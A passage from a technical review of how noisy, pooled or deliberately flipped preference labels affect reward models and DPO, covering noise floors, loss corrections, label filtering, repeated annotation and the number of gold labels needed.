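They split the total excess loss into two parts. One part arises when the network's representation doesn't distinguish between different answers, and a richer representation reduces it. The other comes from cycles and similar inconsistencies, which a richer representation can expose. For example, a cycle among the three answers doesn't show up if the network can't distinguish them. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and other preference data, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

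In their theory, a larger representation cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because it contains all the information in the smaller ones and a flexible scoring layer can ignore the additional detail. Where the measured total did rise, the likely causes are limited data or imperfect optimisation.

### Identical votes with different meanings

No choice of training loss lets pooled votes always reveal average utility. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 points from a piece of information and 80% lose 1 point. Including it raises average utility by 1.2. If the 20% gained only 2 points, including it would lower the average by 0.4. The votes split 20 to 80 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method fails on some problem of this kind, even with unlimited comparisons.

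Their proof assumes that each user's choice depends only on which answer is better for them. If users choose less consistently when they care less, how often they choose each answer gives information about how strong their preferences are. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Even then, one vote per user is not enough to tell which answer has the higher average reward. If a fifth of users have a reward gap of 5 in favour of the first answer and the rest have a gap of 1 in favour of the second, the average gap is 0.2 in favour of the first. But the first answer wins only 41% of the votes, because each user casts one vote regardless of the size of their gap.

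Repeating the same comparison with the same user reveals the strength of that user's preference. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters, Aiyer and Shao show that on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats per user and task are enough, and that no method can succeed with fewer in the worst case. The obvious approach, estimating each user's utility gap within its known limits and then averaging, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Truncating the estimates at those limits biases them, and adding users doesn't remove the bias.

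One of their better methods replaces each user's log-odds with a sum that has very little bias. If a user picks the first answer W times out of k, the estimate is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − W)). When the true log-odds are 3, the estimate averages about 2.0 with five repeats and 2.8 with twenty. Few datasets have close to twenty repeats per user. In an early release of votes from the public chatbot arena, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. The method also requires repeated answers to be independent and all users to be equally consistent for a given gap in utility, because otherwise it can't distinguish a careless user with strong preferences from a careful user with weak ones.

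Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what we can learn about a disagreement from anonymous votes. An even split could mean that every annotator chooses at random, that two equal camps have firm and opposite preferences, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. The votes are the same in all three cases. The suitable response is to average out the noise in the first case, train separate models for the two camps in the second, and ask for a clearer prompt in the third.

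They measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance across annotators of their average vote, with votes counted as +1 and −1. With a 65–35 split, τ could be anywhere from 0, if all annotators waver equally, to 0.91, if they belong to two fixed camps. Asking the same people again settles the matter, because

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = τ/2.

If two annotators disagree on 35% of comparisons and each contradicts their own earlier choice on 25%, τ is 0.2. Comparing the small retest described earlier with the agreement rates of other datasets would suggest a τ near zero, but the retest and agreement rates come from different comparisons. Letting annotators abstain separates forced choices from real ones.

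*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that represents disagreement separately from quality. A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores, so it can't distinguish a large but contested difference from a small one. The proposed model gives each answer an average score and a spread. Comparisons alone don't determine these values, because doubling all averages and spreads leaves every preference probability unchanged. Labels marking whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds determine both. For example, if 84% of judgements put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If 69% put it above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

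The experimental evidence for this approach is mixed. Adding threshold labels from a language model when training a small model on MultiPref raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4%, but lowered it from 59.3% to 58.2% on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The added labels also transfer a stronger model's judgements of quality, so the gain on RewardBench doesn't show that separating quality from disagreement helped.

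### Choosing what the reward should measure

A developer who pools annotators with different tastes has to define the gold label before measuring the model's error against it. If the gold label is the majority's choice, recorded votes from a representative group have no noise floor, although a Bradley-Terry fit may still converge to a different ranking. If the gold label is the answer with the higher average utility, a noise floor can remain even when every annotator reports their preference without error.

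Neither target is neutral. Average utility protects a minority with a lot at stake, but it requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count, which developers get by default, limits the influence of extreme preferences but rewards strategic voting. In the example with three answers, the 60% who like A best could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's share of wins would then fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first.

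## What happens when preference labels are corrupted on purpose?

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Researchers get around this by flipping some labels themselves, so they know which pairs they changed. They then train on the altered data and measure how much worse the model becomes.

The theory predicts very different results depending on which labels are flipped. The table shows how often a model would pick the better answer, assuming that the original labels are all correct and that the model learns the majority label for each kind of pair after the flips.

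| Labels flipped | Uniform flips, 11 labels per kind | Uniform flips, 101 labels per kind | All flips on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| 30% | 92% | 100% | 70% |
| 40% | 75% | 98% | 60% |
| 45% | 63% | 84% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, the majority label stays correct until that chance reaches one half, so accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply. With more labels, the sharp drop starts at a higher flip rate and is steeper. But the gaps between rewards start to shrink as soon as any labels are flipped.

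When all the flips fall on the same pairs, they reverse the majority label on those pairs, and collecting more labels doesn't help. The last column isn't the worst case. Flipping only 51% of the labels on a fifth of the pairs would change about 10% of all labels but lower the model's accuracy by 20 points.

### Uniform flips

Wu's participants seldom noticed when a page swapped their choices. Wu also swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in the helpful-harmless dataset's 160,800 training pairs, and trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million weights) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), for a single pass over the data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

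The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at a swap rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, it fell by 17.4 points and was no better than chance. This matches the theory, which predicts that accuracy falls slowly at first and collapses only at high swap rates.

The average margin, meaning the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, fell at much lower swap rates. Wu estimates that it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. If a model could fit every pair freely, its margin would halve at a swap rate of 25% at most, and at 16.3% if a typical margin were about 2.7 before any labels were swapped. The smaller model's result fits this theory. The larger model's margin halved above the 25% limit, so that model can't have reached the ideal fit.

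Wu is partly right to conclude that accuracy is too blunt a measure to reveal corrupted labels. At a swap rate of 10%, the smaller model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, yet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. However, two models trained on identical labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps may not explain all of the 11.3%. Accuracy should also stay stable if most of the ranking survives the swaps.

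The swaps also made rewards depend more on answer length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a swap rate of 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information about quality, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random labels are very unlikely to have taught the model to favour long answers, so this tendency probably comes from the network itself and becomes more visible as the labels become less informative.

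To test whether the corruption harms the policy, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. Picking with a model trained on uncorrupted labels raised this score by 0.335, while picking with one trained on half-swapped labels didn't raise it. Because the scoring model was itself trained on human labels, the test measures agreement with that model, including any biases it has. The corrupted models' own scores rose with the number of candidates, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. But the highest score rises with more candidates under any scoring rule, even a random one.

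### Flipped labels as a smaller dataset

If uniform flips only slow learning, they should have the same effect as removing data. By the earlier conversion between noisy and gold labels, n labels with a share s flipped are about as informative as (1 − 2s)²n of the original labels. At a swap rate of 30%, Wu's 160,800 labels are still as informative as about 26,000, which helps explain the small drop in accuracy. A smaller dataset should lose accuracy at a lower swap rate.

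Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* on HelpSteer2, with 8,677 training comparisons. Their labels have seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer through a tie to a strong preference for the other, and their loss uses all seven. They replaced a share of the labels with random levels and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. A random level favors the wrong answer three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels makes about 21% of all labels wrong. This leaves half of the signal, the same as flipping 25% of labels uniformly.

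| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Worth in original labels | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8,677 | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 4,900 | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 2,200 | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 540 | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 53.2% | 45.2% |

On RewardBench, accuracy fell by about four points at the first step, more than in Wu's much larger dataset, and collapsed only when no signal remained. Accuracy on the second benchmark, RM-Bench, followed the same pattern but changed less. All runs used the same random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, for example, accuracy was higher with three quarters of the labels replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%).

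Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference but can turn a slight one into a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label, and they take this as evidence of robustness. The result shows that annotators need not agree on how much better an answer is, but it doesn't show what happens when they pick the wrong answer.

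Changing the type of reward model can reduce the harm from noisy labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion weights on 40,000 comparisons at noise rates of 10 to 40%. They compared the usual Bradley-Terry model with one that builds the reward from a small number of non-negative features. At 40% noise, their model did up to 16.7% better than the Bradley-Terry model, and about as well as the Bradley-Terry model did at 10 to 20% noise.

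If that noise consists of uniform flips, the 40,000 labels carried about as much information as 1,600 clean ones at the 40% rate. Their model also did well with few labels. After training on 1,000 comparisons, it matched the RewardBench performance of a Bradley-Terry model trained on 20,000. So when labels are limited, a method can clearly beat the standard one on the same noisy labels, even if both would learn the right ranking with enough labels. Part of the advantage is unrelated to noise, since their model was also 5.4 points more accurate on held-out comparisons without added noise.

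### A test with known rewards

All of these studies started from datasets that already contained errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, avoided this by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and using them to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. In the noiseless version, they always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. In the noisy version, they sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

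They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. With too many candidates, a reward model starts to pick answers that it overrates, so they recorded the highest true reward each model reached at any number of candidates. The gain over an average answer grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

A simple argument leads to this formula. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the quality of the rest. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is on average at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues prove that the upper limit has the same form with noisy labels, and that some methods come within a constant factor of it. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise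 it by only 40%.

For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain without noise and 95.1% with it. With noise, ln M without the square root fitted about as well (95.4%), so the exact shape is uncertain. The gain clearly kept growing, even though a third of the labels disagreed with the true ranking. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

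This experiment can only measure how much the noise slows learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the higher true reward wins more than half the time on every pair, so the noise floor is zero by construction. Most flips also fall on pairs with similar true rewards, where they do the least harm. The 33.6% are errors if the gold label is the answer with the higher score, but if the gold label is a draw from the same Bradley-Terry probabilities, the noisy dataset contains no errors.

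### A guarantee for models that stop training early

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee against uniform flips for a language model trained directly on comparisons. One way to train a model like this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

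Their theorem describes prompts as points on a sphere in d dimensions. The points form two clusters. In one, the model should prefer a certain answer, and in the other it should prefer the opposite one. The number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Someone flips each of N labels with probability ε, and training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. If the clusters are far enough apart and

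ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln N / N) ),

then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the error on new, correctly labelled examples is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ),

where c is a constant.

The error bound doesn't depend on the flip rate, so noise below the threshold doesn't weaken the guarantee. The threshold approaches one half as N grows. If γ were ½ and the unspecified constant were 1, the threshold would be about 19% for 2,000 labels and 46% for 200,000. The number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which contains the same factor as the earlier bounds for classification.

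The guarantee depends heavily on concentration. In 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 0.00004 for γ = ½ but 0.47 for γ = ⅛, where the result guarantees almost nothing.

Early stopping probably explains much of this robustness. Like a strong weight penalty, it keeps reward gaps close to zero, where any smooth loss is robust to uniform label flips in much the same way as the unhinged loss. If training continues for much longer, the gaps grow and the model may begin to memorise wrong labels.

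Im and Li first checked the theorem on artificial clusters in 512 dimensions, with 200 to 2,000 labels and 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed nearly flat over a wider range of flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more labels. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, raising the flip rate from 0% to 50% in steps of 5 points. One dataset tests for a willingness to make acausal trades and the other for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the acausal-trade dataset, where the model's internal representations separate the preferred and rejected statements better. On the safety dataset, accuracy soon began to fall almost in a straight line.

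They chose these datasets for being cleaner than the helpful-harmless data, but the datasets are also much simpler. In the theorem, every example involves the same two possible answers, whereas a reward model has to compare long answers that differ in many ways. The results also held for a second kind of noise, in which errors are more common near the boundary between the clusters. Under both kinds of noise, the majority label is still correct everywhere, so these experiments again measure only how much noise slows learning.

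### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the clearest sign of a noise floor in *When Human Preferences Flip*. For each pair of answers, they calculated a flip probability from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their implicit rewards. They then flipped the label of every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, tuning the calculation so that this affected 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the training data. Similar pairs therefore tend to be flipped together, and most labels in those groups are wrong.

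The experiments used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, trained with ordinary DPO and tested on pairs without added flips. HH_Golden is a version of the helpful-harmless data in which chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. UltraFeedback is harder. The predictions in the table assume that the model learns the reversed preference wherever labels were flipped and stays as accurate as before everywhere else.

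| Labels flipped | HH_Golden, measured | HH_Golden, predicted | UltraFeedback, measured | UltraFeedback, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The measured accuracies stay within five points of the predictions. Accuracy falls steadily from the start, without the plateau seen with uniform flips. On HH_Golden, the drop roughly equals the share of flipped labels. This looks like a noise floor, though Xu and colleagues don't describe it as one. But they didn't vary the number of labels, and a network that memorised its training labels would show a similar decline. Only training on more data would show whether the error is permanent.

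Larger models seem less affected by such flips. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% with 20% of labels flipped and 65.0% with 40% flipped. If it would score about 79% with no labels flipped, the same calculation predicts 67% and 56%. The larger model may have applied correct preferences learned from similar pairs outside the flipped region.

Methods designed for a constant flip rate helped little. With 40% of labels flipped, three of them scored between 57% and 62% on HH_Golden, while the method that Xu and colleagues propose scored 98.8%. Their method estimates a flip probability for each pair from the answers' lengths while it trains the language model. This result doesn't contradict the two-world argument, because the method assumes that flips follow a simple function of known features. That assumption nearly held in this experiment, where a function of the same form generated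 the flips, but it may not hold for human errors.

Flipping labels can harm the trained policy far more than the drop in accuracy indicates. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels lowered DPO's accuracy by five points, but its win rate against the starting model, as judged by another language model, fell from 87% to 34%. Win rates are an erratic measure, though. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of labels flipped, but was 64% with 40% flipped. Xu and colleagues also cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that flipping another 10% of labels can reduce the win rate by 30%.

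Wu also tried targeted swaps, and the results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. The smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model after the low-margin swaps and 23% after the high-margin swaps, compared with 20% when the same share of pairs was swapped at random.

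The theory predicts the opposite. Suppose preferences split 95 to 5 on clear pairs and 55 to 45 on close calls. Reversing the majority on 30% of all pairs adds 27 percentage points to the excess risk if the reversed pairs are clear, but only 3 if they are close. Wu doesn't explain how the margins of the training pairs were measured, and the low-margin pairs may not have been close calls, so the experiment is weak evidence that errors on close calls do the most damage.

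Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots that learn to walk or run from comparisons between short clips of movement. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward, and the researchers then corrupted 10 to 40% of the labels. In some versions, errors were more common when two clips were similar, when the forces on the robot's joints differed strongly, or when the reward model's predictions were uncertain. The researchers compared RIME, a method that detects and filters out random errors, with methods that don't filter noise.

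In most settings, the methods without a filter did better. Li and colleagues explain that errors tied to visible features are harder to detect than random ones. Filters of this kind typically look for labels that are hard for the model to fit, and errors with a pattern are easy to fit. For the walking robot, however, RIME performed better with errors that depended on joint forces than with uniform errors. These experiments measure how well the robot moves, which also depends on how well reinforcement learning works, so they don't give a noise floor for the reward model.

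### What artificial flips leave untested

Most of these studies flip labels in data that already contains errors. Wu estimates that the helpful-harmless data has 10 to 15% noise because researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of it. That estimate is probably too low. If every pair has one right answer and both groups err independently at the same rate, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24%. If the researchers never erred, the annotators' rate would be 37%. Im and Li cite a figure of 25 to 30%. If 24% of labels are already wrong, swapping 30% of all labels makes about 40% wrong, and the "0% swapped" model used for comparison was also trained on noisy labels.

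The test labels usually contain the same errors, so measured accuracy falls less than accuracy on gold labels. If 24% of test labels are wrong at random, a one-point drop in gold-label accuracy lowers measured accuracy by only about half a point. Wu's 4.5-point drop at a swap rate of 30% would then be a drop of about 9 points on gold labels.

Uniform flips also can't reveal an error floor that already exists, because a majority that was wrong before the flips is still wrong afterwards. A reward model that has learned to favour long, incorrect answers could therefore pass every test with uniform flips, especially if the test labels favour those answers too.

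The largest gap is that none of these studies injected directional noise, such as a bias towards long answers. Even the targeted schemes flip a pair with the same probability whichever answer is better. To measure how low the error can go with directional noise, researchers could start from known rewards, as Aouad and colleagues did, and flip 30% of the labels that favour the shorter answer but only 5% of the others. They would then train on increasing numbers of comparisons and record the error at which the model stops improving.

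## What do gold labels, repeated annotation or knowledge of the noise add?

A developer who knew both flip rates for every pair could remove the noise floor using only noisy labels. The two-world argument would no longer apply, because the developer could use the flip rates to tell which world is real. In practice, developers rarely know the rates, but they can assume the rates follow a simple pattern, ask several annotators about the same pair, or pay for some gold labels.

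### Correcting the loss when the flip rates are known

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to use known flip rates. They replace the loss with one whose average over the annotators' mistakes equals the loss on the gold label. Let ℓ₊ be a model's loss on a pair if the label favours the first answer, and ℓ₋ its loss if the label favours the second. The corrected losses ℓ̃₊ and ℓ̃₋ have to satisfy one equation for each possible gold label:

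(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃₊ + ρ₊ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₊

ρ₋ℓ̃₊ + (1 − ρ₋)ℓ̃₋ = ℓ₋

The solution is

ℓ̃₊ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃₋ = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

In the example of the annotators who like long answers, the short answer is listed first, ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.05. The short answer is better with probability 0.6 but gets only 44% of the recorded labels. The corrected values for the 0-1 loss follow.

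| Model's choice | Loss if the label says "short" | Loss if the label says "long" | Average over recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −0.46 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Long answer | 1.46 | −0.08 | 0.60 |

The averages equal the error rates on gold labels. Without the correction, they would be 0.56 and 0.44, and ERM would choose the long answer.

When flip rates are the same for every example, Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method that weights the two kinds of label differently. With the rates above, each vote for the short answer would count five thirds as much as a vote for the long one, so the short answer would win with more than 37.5% of the votes.

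For the Bradley-Terry loss with a single flip rate ρ, the correction reduces to one extra term. If z is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the corrected loss is

log(1 + e^(−z)) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ).

The extra term in the corrected loss favors larger gaps, which offsets the shrinkage caused by flipped labels. At a flip rate of 20%, ordinary training shrinks a true gap of 3 to 1.22, while the corrected loss recovers the true gap, given enough labels.

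*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to language models trained directly on comparisons. For a policy with d adjustable weights on fixed features and n comparisons, it bounds the error in the weights by a term of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ρ). Noise therefore multiplies the number of labels needed to reach a given bound by the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

The correction has another drawback when a network is flexible enough to memorise its labels. At a flip rate of 20%, the extra term lowers the loss by a third of a point for every point added to the reward gap, without limit. A network that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap in favour of every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The correction works on average over many labels, so it helps only if the network has to treat many pairs alike.

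A correction with one flip rate for all pairs also can't remove a noise floor, because it never changes which answer has the majority. In a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fitted linear rewards to labels with 10 to 40% random flips. Robust DPO, which makes this kind of correction, reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41, but the angle between the fitted and true weights stayed at 0.38. A linear model's ranking depends only on the direction of its weights, so the correction improved the sizes of the reward gaps but not the ranking.

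### What single labels leave open

Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. both prove their theorems assuming that the learner knows the flip rates, and suggest tuning these rates by cross-validation in practice. If the noise is directional, this tuning requires gold labels in the validation set. With noisy validation labels, the model that follows the annotators' majority scores highest, so tuning would favour leaving the bias in.

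The training labels don't determine the rates either if these vary freely between pairs. They determine only η̃, and any clean posterior strictly between 0 and 1 fits any noisy posterior in the same range. If η is higher than η̃, the two fit when ρ₋ is zero and ρ₊ is 1 − η̃/η. If η is lower, they fit when ρ₊ is zero and ρ₋ is (η̃ − η)/(1 − η). Even a 90% majority for the first answer could therefore be wrong. With η = 0.4, this would happen if annotators chose the first answer 83% of the time when the clean label favors the second.

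A cap on the noise rules out such extremes. If ρ₊ + ρ₋ is at most ρ, then η lies between (η̃ − ρ)/(1 − ρ) and η̃/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.2, a recorded share of 65% means that η is between 0.56 and 0.81, so the majority is right. A share of 55% means that η is between 0.44 and 0.69, so the majority could be wrong. Any recorded majority above (1 + ρ)/2, or 60% in this example, must be right. A developer who trusts the cap knows which pairs to check, but noisy labels can't confirm the cap.

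A developer who assumes the noise follows a pattern has less to learn. If annotators' only bias is towards length, and it works the same way on every prompt, the developer has to learn a handful of numbers instead of two per pair. But a wrong assumption can create errors. Suppose users prefer the long answer 56% of the time and annotators report this faithfully. A developer who corrects for a length bias anyway, using the rates above, would conclude that the short answer is better with probability 0.6, and would add an excess risk of 0.12 on a pair that plain ERM gets right.

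### Searching for suspicious labels

Some methods look for individual labels that seem wrong instead of estimating flip rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes one called SelectiveRM, which compares each recorded label with the model's predictions for similar answers. It scores each pairing of a label and a prediction by adding the distance between the two answers' embeddings to the disagreement between the label and the prediction. It then finds the matching with the lowest total score for a fixed fraction of the labels, ignores the rest, updates the model on the matched labels and repeats. The best fraction was roughly the share of correct labels, so the developer needs some idea of the overall noise level.

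This filter works if wrong labels differ from the labels on similar answers. According to the paper, noise that resembles a systematic pattern could defeat the method. A shared bias towards long answers is an example. If most annotators wrongly choose the long answer, the correct labels differ from the rest, and the filter would remove them. The paper's bound on the error against gold labels doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the examples the filter keeps.

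Luo and colleagues study how well anyone could detect wrong labels. Suppose the true reward gap Δ for a comparison is known, and the label is equally likely to be an honest Bradley-Terry choice or the reverse of one. Even the best guess about which it is will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. To find every flipped label among n comparisons, the gaps have to grow in proportion to ln n. For 100,000 comparisons, every pair would need a gap of about 11.5, far larger than the gaps in ordinary preference data. This limit applies to individual labels, so a developer can still know how often annotators err on a type of pair without knowing which labels are wrong.

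Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1 the label counts as usual, at ½ the method ignores it, and at 0 the method treats it as reversed. Comparisons keep a weight of 1 unless the model's predictions strongly contradict their labels. Training alternates between updating these weights and updating the model.

They tested the method on a language model with 1.5 billion weights and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They used another reward model to judge the results. The table shows how often each trained model beat a model trained with ordinary DPO and no added flips.

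| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, given the flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing treats every recorded label as correct with probability 1 − ρ. It resembles robust DPO, but it shrinks the reward gaps between answers, whereas robust DPO widens them. If the better answer gets 80% of the votes because 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary training fits a gap of 1.39, which the noise has already shrunk. Smoothing with ρ = 0.2 lowers the target share to 68% and the gap to 0.75. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan mention earlier work in which the same loss improved a reward model, so the evidence on label smoothing is mixed.

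The two best methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, adjust individual labels, but accurate detection of flipped labels doesn't explain their success. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO mixes each label with its reverse according to how strongly the model disagrees. Its corrections fell on flipped and unflipped labels in proportion to their numbers, as they would by chance, yet it did as well as RW-DPO. Both also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels. They may have removed errors already in UltraFeedback, or their gains may have come mostly from limiting the influence of labels that contradict the model.

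We can't learn much about shared bias from either result, because the flips were random. In one simulation, Luo and colleagues made the flips depend on a feature unrelated to quality, similar to a length bias. The angle between fitted and true weights was 0.59 for ordinary DPO, 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.15 with correct labels. RW-DPO recovered about 6% of the directional accuracy lost to the flips.

### Several votes on the same pair

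As the patchy dataset showed, extra votes reduce independent mistakes but make mistakes that most annotators share more common. Taking the majority of five votes lowers a 30% error rate to 16% but raises a 60% error rate to 68%.

Even when annotators make mistakes independently, repeated votes may not be the best use of a budget. By the earlier conversion, a label with a flip rate of 30% is worth 0.16 gold labels, so five such labels on five different pairs are worth 0.8. Five votes on the same pair give one majority label with an error rate of 16%, which is worth 0.45. Spreading the votes over more pairs is better for training if the network pools similar pairs and doesn't memorise individual labels. Repetition is useful mainly because it shows how divided annotators are on each pair.

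Repeated annotation can also reveal the flip rates under certain conditions. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces an earlier proof that three independent noisy labels per item are enough to identify flip rates that vary between items, and that two are not. To illustrate why the third vote matters, suppose three people vote on each pair in a large group of similar pairs, where the short answer is better in 60% of the pairs and the flip rates are those used above, ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.05.

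| | Short better in 60%, ρ₊ = 0.30, ρ₋ = 0.05 | Short better in 45%, ρ₊ = 0.21, ρ₋ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator chooses "short" | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Two annotators both choose "short" | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| All three choose "short" | 20.6% | 22.6% |

With two votes per pair, nobody could tell the two cases apart, although the short answer is usually better in one and usually worse in the other. The third vote separates them. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the three percentages in a column, written as fractions. An annotator's chance of choosing "short" is 1 − ρ₊ when the short answer is better and ρ₋ when it is not. These two chances are the solutions of

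t² − st + (sm₁ − m₂) = 0, where s = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²).

For the first column, s is 0.75 and the solutions are 0.70 and 0.05, as they should be. Distinguishing 20.6% from 22.6% takes thousands of pairs with three votes each.

The proof relies on Kruskal's theorem about hidden variables. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the theorem for constant flip rates and requires the votes to be independent given the gold label. The votes must also carry some information about the gold label. The equation has two solutions, and assigning the larger one to pairs where the short answer is better assumes that annotators do better than chance overall.

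Two of these requirements are hard to meet for preference data. First, the gold label has to vary within the group. If the short answer is better in every pair, or in none, the three votes look like independent coin flips with a 44% chance of "short". More votes then can't show whether annotators are wrong 56% or 44% of the time.

Second, shared tastes violate the independence assumption. Suppose the first answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, and annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time whatever its quality. Their votes agree more often than they would by chance, and the calculation attributes this agreement to the gold label. The result would be that the longer answer is always better and that annotators make random mistakes 20% of the time. The method finds whatever hidden yes-or-no property best explains the annotators' agreement, and only a gold label can show whether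 that property is quality.

### How many gold labels a decision takes

Gold labels can overrule the annotators, but each decision may need many of them. In the sharper version of the two-world argument, the clean posterior was 0.625 in one world and 0.375 in the other. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, limits the chance that a majority of n gold labels points the wrong way to

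e^(−2n × 0.125²) = e^(−n/32).

This bound falls to 5% at n = 96. It is cautious, and an exact calculation gives just over 40 gold labels. Either number applies to each group of pairs that the developer has to judge separately. With 100 groups whose flip rates are unrelated, the bound requires 9,600 gold labels, and up to five of the 100 decisions may still be wrong.

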